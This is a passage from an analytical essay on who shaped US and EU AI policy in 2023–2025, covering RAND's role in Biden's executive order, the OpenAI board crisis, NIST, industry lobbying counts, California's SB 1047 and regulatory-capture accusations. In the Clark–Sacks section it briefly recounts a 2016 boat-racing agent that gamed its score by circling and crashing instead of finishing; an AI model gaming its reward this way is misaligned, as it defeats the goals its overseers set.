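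The spending also makes a takeover look unlikely. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro's own article. Adding Open Philanthropy's much larger grants to think tanks narrows the gap a lot, and a fellow inside an office may have more influence than a lobbyist outside it. But Politico had found somewhat more than a dozen fellows, only four of whom worked for individual senators.

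### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon's December article had better evidence, because it concerned a particular document, the executive order Biden had signed on October 30. Section 4 of the order required companies to report to the government on how they trained the most powerful models and on the results of their safety tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, to develop guidelines for AI safety.

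Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order, particularly for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, repeated this in a September 2024 letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it.

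RAND accepted part of this. According to Cruz's letter, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, said openly before the signing that RAND was helping, and a spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has since told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order and that its researchers gave technical advice when policymakers asked for it. These statements can all be true, but they don't establish how much of RAND's wording survived or what the White House would have written without it.

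Alstott's six recommendations can't settle that question, because a match between his testimony and the order is preference attainment, which could come from influence or luck. The White House was already moving in this direction, having obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies in July to test their models and share information about risks. Alstott's testimony may also have included ideas that RAND and the White House were already discussing. The drafts are stronger evidence, because they show RAND taking part while officials could still change the text. RAND probably affected the details of Section 4, and perhaps its scope. But the order didn't require licenses, which Alstott had been discussing with congressional staff that spring.

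Some retellings relied on much looser matches between the order and the movement's goals. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which appeared within a day or so of Politico's report, called the order "heavily influenced by effective altruism". As an example of how the order mirrored the movement's goals, Fox News cited its statement that benefiting from AI "requires mitigating its substantial risks", which almost anyone who wanted any regulation of AI could have written. The order also had sections on workers, privacy and civil rights, which AI ethics researchers had been raising for years.

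### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and its most famous. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors charged him with fraud the next month. His trial was in its second week when Bordelon's first article came out. The jury convicted him on November 2, 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit.

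FTX gave reporters a recent example of a rich effective altruist whose good intentions had hidden wrongdoing, though it had nothing to do with the Senate fellowships. Articles on AI policy began to mention Bankman-Fried in passing to explain the movement. Spiked named him and Moskovitz as sources of the money that had rescued these ideas from obscurity.

The FTX scandal also gave people a reason to play down their links to effective altruism. Matsakis reported that Colson had recently tried to distance himself from the movement, though he had once co-directed a project to start an effective altruist group at every college. A reporter who finds a link that someone has played down can present it as a revelation. This distancing may therefore have made the network look more secretive, and so more powerful, than it would have a year earlier.

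On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was set to return. VentureBeat observed that the board's non-employee directors all had connections to effective altruism, and many people concluded that the movement had tried to take control of the leading AI company.

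The connections were uneven. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley held a position at RAND, and Cruz called her an advocate of effective altruism in his letter. Adam D'Angelo's clearest link was a seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. Because the board had six members, these three also needed the vote of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to remove Altman. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. The episode is also poor evidence of the movement's power because Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner and McCauley left the board.

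OpenAI's leadership crisis still affected the coverage. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, introducing Zwetsloot that month, noted that his first funder had also backed OpenAI, which had just been through a "chaotic leadership and governance shakeup". Horizon had played no part in it. The October article appeared before the crisis, but the articles on RAND and the culture clash appeared soon after people with effective altruist ties had dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's well-known chief executive.

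### The dispute at NIST

In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee asked how NIST's new AI Safety Institute would award research money and who would oversee it, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). Politico reported that they had criticized NIST for not announcing a competition, and that a possible grant to RAND was at the center of the dispute. Their objection was about procedure and would have applied to any favored recipient, but RAND's involvement made it part of the story about effective altruism.

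In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. The article said they feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed the hiring through, and the article said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had chosen him herself.

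All of this rested on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge. The article didn't say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave, so readers couldn't judge whether "revolt" was justified. The sources may well have been right that some staff objected. The one outside expert in the article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, understood why staff might be uneasy about measuring hypothetical risks. But he also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

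Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives his title as Head of AI Safety. Slashdot's headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, was wrong, because Elizabeth Kelly ran the institute. The Ars Technica article that Slashdot excerpted was more careful, and described the staff opposition as "rumors" and VentureBeat's report as "controversial".

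Christiano's appointment is good evidence that someone from the community could get a senior technical post despite objections. But the institute was small. On the day of VentureBeat's report, Schumer announced up to $10 million to set it up, less than a tenth of what Britain had promised its taskforce.

### How people in AI policy received the coverage

Many AI ethics researchers thought the coverage confirmed what they had been saying. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had already coined an acronym, TESCREAL, for a group of overlapping beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Spiked used it to explain who had captured Westminster. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, later cited Clarke's article in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which argued that fears of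 extinction had become the main focus in 2023 and had often drawn attention away from harms that companies were already causing.

This argument depends on attention being limited, so that time spent on extinction leaves less for discrimination. That is plausible for a single hearing, but less clearly true of policy as a whole. Biden's order dealt with both, and at the Bletchley summit, which was supposedly dominated by people worried about extinction, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about misinformation as a threat to democracy.

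Effective altruists disagreed online about the October article. Some thought Politico had held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders, and complained that reporters never engaged with the years of writing on how likely an AI catastrophe was. Others found the questions about investments, board seats and family ties entirely reasonable. One was about 70 percent confident that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with the usual ways companies and foundations court Congress. Another told the rest to stop complaining about journalists and make their case to the public, and added that the movement had much weaker evidence for its AI work than for its global health charities.

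For its January article, VentureBeat asked people outside the movement about its influence. Mark Beall, who used to run AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that officials were not being duped. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, thought effective altruism was "not particularly helpful" to AI policy and said nobody could impose an ideology on his colleagues. Dan deBeaubien, who leads AI research at a cybersecurity training company, knew of the movement but seemed to think of it mainly as an AI ethics organization. If the movement dominated Washington's approach to AI security, people in that business would presumably know it better. But these were only a handful of interviews, and some of the speakers had interests of their own. Beall had co-founded a company that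 offered AI testing to the government, and the executives who criticized the movement's fears worked for competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From news story to Senate inquiry

In July 2024, Cruz opened an official inquiry that drew on the coverage. He wrote to four federal agencies about staff on loan from outside organizations, and his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites Bordelon's October article in a footnote. The committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, shifted the focus from the foundation in the press coverage to the tech industry, and suggested that agencies were using the loan program to hire "Big Tech AI employees".

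Cruz inferred that outsiders had done some of the work on Biden's order, because the agencies had said they needed hundreds of new people to carry it out, had hired only 150, and had still finished on time. That is possible, but agencies also exaggerate how many staff they need. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Cruz was still asking the agencies for information about any such employees, so he had made the claim in his headline before he had enough evidence for it.

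Donors don't always pay the salaries of people on loan to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that when Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the Biden White House, Georgetown kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month.

Cruz's September letter to RAND departed further from the original reporting. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has never had that role. He listed Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic nine months after Matheny had stepped down. He also presented the order as a way for the government to control what Americans could see and say online, with RAND as an experienced partner in censorship. The critics in Bordelon's reporting had worried that RAND and its funders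 were making Washington care too much about distant catastrophes, but Cruz used the same reporting to accuse RAND of helping to police speech.

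## Did industry lobbying change lawmakers' views in 2024?

By the spring of 2024, some members of Congress sounded less worried about an AI catastrophe than they had a year earlier. Companies that opposed strict rules had been lobbying them for months, which probably had some effect. It is hard to say how much, because other things had changed since 2023 and some members had been doubtful from the start. The effects of lobbying were clearer in California and the European Union, where companies fought over the wording of particular laws.

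### The campaign for open models

Seven months after his article on Open Philanthropy's fellows, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that a new "influence web" led by IBM and Meta was gaining ground in Washington. Their allies included the chip designer Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller AI startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Bordelon called the effort loosely coordinated, and its members had different interests. Meta gave its models away, Nvidia sold chips to companies that trained models, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in startups that might have to comply with new rules.

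Much of the campaign defended open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Licensing is especially awkward for these models because the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies. The campaign's members argued that open release lets small companies compete and outside researchers find flaws. Safety advocates replied that users can remove the safeguards, and that nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

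The campaign also warned that strict rules would let China overtake the United States in AI. This argument appealed to both parties, but it is somewhat at odds with the defense of open models, because Chinese companies can download open American models as easily as anyone else.

Its other main argument was that nobody had shown advanced AI to be an existential danger, while the business opportunity was obvious. The AI safety community was vulnerable to this argument because it had little data on loss of control.

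### Who changed their minds?

Bordelon's best example was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. In January 2023, Lieu wrote in the *New York Times* that AI freaked him out, and called for a dedicated federal agency, with a commission to work out the details first. By May 2024, he co-chaired the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. He told Politico that being scared wasn't enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

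The other co-chair, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI. According to Politico, he had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. But Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, so he probably didn't need IBM to explain it to him. His remark about his colleagues also described other people's opinions, and as an opponent of licensing he had a reason to say that support for it was fading.

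There is better evidence that Lieu's views changed, but not of why. His demand for a specific harm matches both the campaign's argument and what Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who was no ally of the industry, had asked in Politico the previous October. Either could have persuaded him, or he could have reached the same position after noticing that a year had passed since GPT-4 without a disaster.

Biden's executive order had also removed some of the urgency. Senator Todd Young told Politico that the more people learned about some of these models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done. If he was right, the order, which was the AI safety community's biggest success in 2023, made it harder to win support for further rules. Young's office had hosted a Horizon fellow, which is some evidence against the claim that the fellows controlled their senators, although the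 evidence is weaker because his fellow specialized in biosecurity.

Not all of Congress had changed its views, either. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators from both parties published a framework for guarding against extreme AI risks, including AI-assisted biological weapons. The framework discussed federal oversight of the most advanced models, with licensing as one option. A few days after Bordelon's article, Chuck Schumer's bipartisan group released its roadmap for AI policy, which called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development. The roadmap mentioned catastrophic risks but left most of the rules to congressional committees. In July the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

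The roadmap and the Commerce Department's advice were both close to what IBM and Meta wanted, so the campaign did well on preference attainment. But Congress usually fails to pass technology laws, and in 2024 it was divided and facing an election. The companies would probably have avoided licensing that year even if they had lobbied much less.

### What senators were already saying in 2023

Some of the campaign's arguments had reached senators long before Politico noticed them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted short passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses repeated and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable,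 and American companies are building it in line with American values.

At the first hearing, in May 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. IBM was still making much the same case a year later. At the second hearing, in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". If senators had already dismissed a pause in 2023, the 2024 campaign can't have persuaded them to dismiss it.

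Leach concludes that industry shaped how senators understood AI, but the order of events sometimes counts against this. Nvidia's William Dally told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle; Senator Cory Booker had already used the same metaphor at the first hearing, four months earlier. Blumenthal, whom Leach presents as resigned to inevitable progress, proposed a licensing system that September.

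The witnesses were also more mixed than Leach suggests. The paper counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which doesn't match its own list of 21. On that list, eight witnesses came purely from the technology industry, three combined industry with academic or ethics work, and two had left the industry. The two who had left were Helen Toner and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and both had come to criticize their old company. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists worried about AI, also testified. Russell gave the largest estimate of the benefits, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, so optimism about AI didn't come only from companies.

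### How many lobbyists worked on AI?

The most quoted figures come from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) counted 1,552 AI lobbyists in 2022 and 3,410 in 2023, a rise of 120 percent. The report counts each pairing of a client with a lobbyist, so a person hired by both Apple and Oracle would count twice. The 2023 total represents 2,136 people.

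Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street*, an article for the news site Sludge, that the number of lobbyists engaged on AI rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, but those figures also count pairings, not people. They come from a second Public Citizen study, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), which added data centers to the search terms, so its totals for earlier years are higher than those in the first study. The second study also counted people, as the table shows. The last column gives a separate count of organizations by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics.

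| Year | People lobbying on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists | Organizations lobbying on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 158 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 458 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 648 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 774 |

By this count, the number of people rose 66 percent in 2023, much less than the 120 percent rise in pairings. Reporters have made other mistakes with these numbers. Copies of a TechCrunch article, *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), give the increase from 458 to 648 organizations as 141 percent, when it is 41 percent. In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI, up from 11 percent in 2023, but the 11 percent is Public Citizen's figure for 2022.

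In the LessWrong post *Fergus Argyll's Shortform*, Fergus Argyll found it hard to believe that 11 percent of lobbyists were working on AI in the year GPT-4 came out. It is even harder to believe of 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. The share is so high because researchers search lobbying reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "autonomous vehicles" and count even a single mention. A lobbyist who spends most of the year on taxes and has one conversation about self-driving trucks counts as an AI lobbyist. Some of the earlier growth also came from relabeling. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* notes that companies began calling their existing analytics and automation products AI in the late 2010s.

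A keyword match also can't show what the lobbyist wanted. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) found mentions of AI in the lobbying reports of Coca-Cola, Nike and five professional sports leagues. AARP, which represents older Americans, lobbied about age discrimination by hiring software, and the Recording Industry Association of America lobbied about the use of AI on creative works. None of them was obviously lobbying against safety rules for frontier models.

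Dollar totals don't isolate AI lobbying either, because lobbyists don't have to divide their fees by issue. The organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying across all issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a narrower figure of almost $130 million for 2025. That figure covers fees to outside firms whose reports mention AI or related terms, including "GPUs" and "internet of things", but excludes companies' in-house lobbyists.

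These methods also miss some lobbying. A company may write "energy infrastructure" when it means data centers, or pay a firm for strategic advice that it doesn't have to disclose. But the growth after 2022 is too large and consistent not to be real, and most of it was corporate. Cheng and Tanglis found that 85 percent of the 2023 pairings involved corporate interests, though the technology industry accounted for only 20 percent.

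In the third quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million on all its federal lobbying, IBM $1.6 million, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had just registered to lobby, $120,000. According to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), lobbying spending across the technology industry rose from $68 million in 2023 to $85.6 million in 2024. Nvidia reported only $640,000 for all of 2024, so it can't have bought much persuasion with registered lobbying that year.

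The AI companies' big increases in lobbying spending came after 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 in early 2025 to $1.56 million in early 2026, and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. This ranking is approximate because Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

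Anthropic lobbies for some safety rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the company's main lobbying subjects. Tanglis and O'Grady also go too far when they conclude that corporate lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation, because their count of lobbyists doesn't show what Congress would have done without them.

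### How companies reach policymakers

Interviews can cover what the filings leave out. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which they defined as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in Europe. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

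Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting, or deciding which questions policymakers ask, came up in 15 interviews. Companies can do this, for example, by presenting AI policy as a race with China, or by publishing voluntary safety practices that then become the starting point for regulation. One congressional staffer described a subtler version, in which companies move the argument into technical detail, where they know more than anyone else.

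Interviewees mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in thirteen interviews. In ten, they mentioned influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power. In nine, they mentioned the control of information, including silence about training data. The media came up in seven interviews, and so did the status of executives, some of whom dismissed outside experts as old and out of touch with how AI is built.

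Several of these channels resemble the ones critics accused effective altruists of using. Interviewees said that companies also pay for technical staff in government, and one thought such staff made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would have the opposite effect. This contrast suggests that a fellowship's politics depend a good deal on who pays for it and whom it attracts.

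The interviews took place in January and February 2024, so they show that arguments about China and open models were circulating months before Politico's report, but not that those arguments persuaded lawmakers. The study measures perceived influence, and giving interviewees a list of channels probably made them mention more of them. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had large grants from Open Philanthropy. Still, the interviewees were more cautious than much of the public debate. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) later described the industry's control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

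Lobbyists describe much of this work as teaching. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that members of Congress "want to be educated" and that teaching them was his group's main activity. A legislator who learns about AI this way may change position without feeling pressured, and may sincerely deny that lobbying played a part.

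### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the most ambitious American attempt so far to regulate frontier models. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. No model was publicly known to have passed that threshold when Wiener introduced the bill, but the next generation would probably pass it.

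SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models from theft, be able to shut down the copies they controlled and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The plan would have had to address "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would not have needed a license to train or release a model, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that took too little care.

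The AI safety community openly backed the bill. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its three official sponsors, alongside the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and, late in the debate, Elon Musk.

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Critics also argued that the bill would favor the largest labs, a claim people have made about AI safety advocacy more generally.

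Some of the opposition's claims were misleading. Opponents warned that developers could go to prison if someone misused their model, but the perjury provision in the early text applied only to developers who deliberately lied to the state. Others said the shutdown rule would end open models, even after Wiener had limited it to copies under the developer's control.

Opponents also attacked the people behind the bill as doomers backed by effective altruist money. They pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI testing company that might profit from mandatory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake and invited the bill's investor opponents to do the same. Those investors had at least as much at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent critic of the bill, had co-founded World Labs, a startup that Andreessen Horowitz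 funded. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which argues that demands for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation, makes a similar complaint about a 2024 policy proposal. Five of the proposal's seventeen authors, including co-founders of World Labs and other AI companies, had company ties that the proposal did not disclose.

The amendments to SB 1047 are the best evidence that lobbying changed policy, and few other cases in AI policy come as close to showing a full causal chain. In July Anthropic publicly offered to support the bill if Wiener revised it, and objected especially to lawsuits over safety practices before any harm had occurred. The August amendments allowed such suits only where a threat was imminent. They also removed the perjury penalty and a proposed state agency, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Wiener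 said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Anthropic didn't get everything it had asked for, but it then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill by large margins at the end of August, although most of the industry opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous and the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He had recently signed 17 other AI bills, so he wasn't opposed to regulation, and he asked Li and other experts to help design better rules.

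Industry probably influenced the veto, though the evidence is less direct than for the amendments. Earlier that month, Newsom had said he worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers, which was also the industry campaign's argument. Pelosi's opposition also made a veto less politically risky for a Democratic governor. But Newsom had his own reasons to protect California's most important industry, and nobody outside his office can say whether he would have signed the bill if the companies had not lobbied against it.

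The veto left the law unchanged, so both sides score zero on attainment, even if the opponents were the reason for it.

Supporters had still gotten a bill on catastrophic risk through the legislature, although most of the industry objected. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, Wiener. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) called it Wiener's "big comeback".

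### The fight over general-purpose models in Europe

Europe had already been through a similar fight. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. That left a gap for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the companies that build these models. The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states' governments.

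In November, with the negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and the law to focus on how people used the models. France had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought him up, saying that he had criticized the technology industry while in government and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral.

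American companies had lobbied on the Act as well. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Another described attempts to widen the exemption for open models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would face the strictest rules. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had pressed for years for the Act to cover general-purpose models. Some small European software companies agreed, because they didn't want to carry the legal burden for flaws in models they had bought from others.

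The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have further duties, including safety testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Developers of open models below it are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice.

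France, Germany and Italy lost on the main question, since the rules are binding and the Commission can fine companies that break them. They got part of what they wanted on open models and codes. Mistral probably gained from the threshold, because few models were then thought to exceed it. The safety community got much of what it wanted, but it had help from the Parliament, copyright holders and smaller companies, so the result is weak evidence of how much power it has on its own.

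In February 2024, weeks after the member states endorsed the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in the company. Some members of the Parliament were angry because they had heard all autumn that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American technology companies.

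## Does AI safety advocacy serve the interests of AI companies?

Critics of SB 1047 said it would favor the largest AI labs, although most of those labs tried to stop it. Since 2023, people who agree on little else have accused the AI safety community of helping big AI companies by asking for rules that only big companies can afford. Some also say that talk of extinction helps these companies by drawing attention away from harms they are causing now. Some kinds of rules could plausibly favor big companies, but there is much less evidence that anyone planned this.

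### How safety rules could protect large labs

The argument that safety rules help large AI companies rests on fixed costs. Writing a safety plan, hiring auditors and protecting a model from theft may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so the same rule takes a bigger share of the small company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic, which had annualized revenue of $7 billion in October 2025, would spend less than a tenth of one percent. If the startup then left the market, Anthropic would have one fewer competitor and might gain more than it spent on compliance.

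Critics also point out that some of the people asking for the rules shared funders, friends and former colleagues with OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that the advocacy protects established companies, either by design or in effect. The ties matter mainly if the protection is deliberate, because a rule that ruins startups as a side effect will do so regardless of who proposed it.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who worries about bias and privacy, was mainly concerned with the effect of a licensing system. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, she predicted that only some companies could cope with one, which would entrench "existing monopolies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian came closer to alleging a plan, describing "an agenda to control the development of large language models". He thought that limits on who could work on risky AI would favor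 today's leading companies.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz later fought SB 1047, made a different version of the argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of the Baptists, who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and the bootleggers, who liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors. Andreessen cast people who sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists and AI executives who wanted protection from startups as the bootleggers, though he suspected that some of the Baptists were being paid. On this theory, an advocate can be completely honest and still be useful to a company. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts safety advocates as the Baptists.

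Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* pointed out that the policies Andreessen was spending millions to promote would benefit his firm's large portfolio of AI companies. Raji wanted stricter rules about harms that AI already causes, while Andreessen wanted the government to leave AI developers mostly alone.

Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, and says few writers have examined the problem in detail. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. By that definition, a rule that accidentally hurt startups would be bad but would not count as capture. Metcalf argues for caution, and the risk of capture could be high even if little has occurred so far.

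### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The best-known accusation of deliberate capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI. He was responding to a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on October 13, 2025.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) said he was "deeply afraid" and compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes are real creatures, not clothes on a chair. He recalled an AI agent that OpenAI had trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race because it could score more by circling, crashing and setting itself on fire. Clark thought that today's language models posed the same problem and were beginning to help build their successors.

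His policy proposals were milder. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, monitor their products for harm to children and mental health, and publish what they knew about misaligned systems. He also told his audience to spend less time persuading people and more time listening to them.

The next day, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found this "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration about many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He argued that simple transparency rules, with thresholds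 to protect startups, would be like labels on food and medicine, and could help AI avoid restrictive regulation like the nuclear industry's.

A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million defense agreement, and said it preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

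The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is hard to justify. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, but Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had introduced a stricter bill the year before without Anthropic's support. Anthropic also opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 to 1, a margin much too wide to credit to one company.

The charge of fear-mongering also implies that Clark didn't mean what he said. Zeff (2025), who was in the audience, writes in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that he thought Clark's fears were genuine. He adds that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. That doesn't fully answer the charge, because a company can antagonize the federal government and still get a law it likes in California, and sincere fears can still be profitable. Clark's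 own earlier remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" is easy to read cynically.

Leicht, who writes about AI politics, suggests that Sacks kept attacking the AI safety community because doing so carried little political risk. Powerful Republicans cared about jobs and child safety, so attacking people who worried about those issues would have split his own party. But there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators".

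### Would small companies pay?

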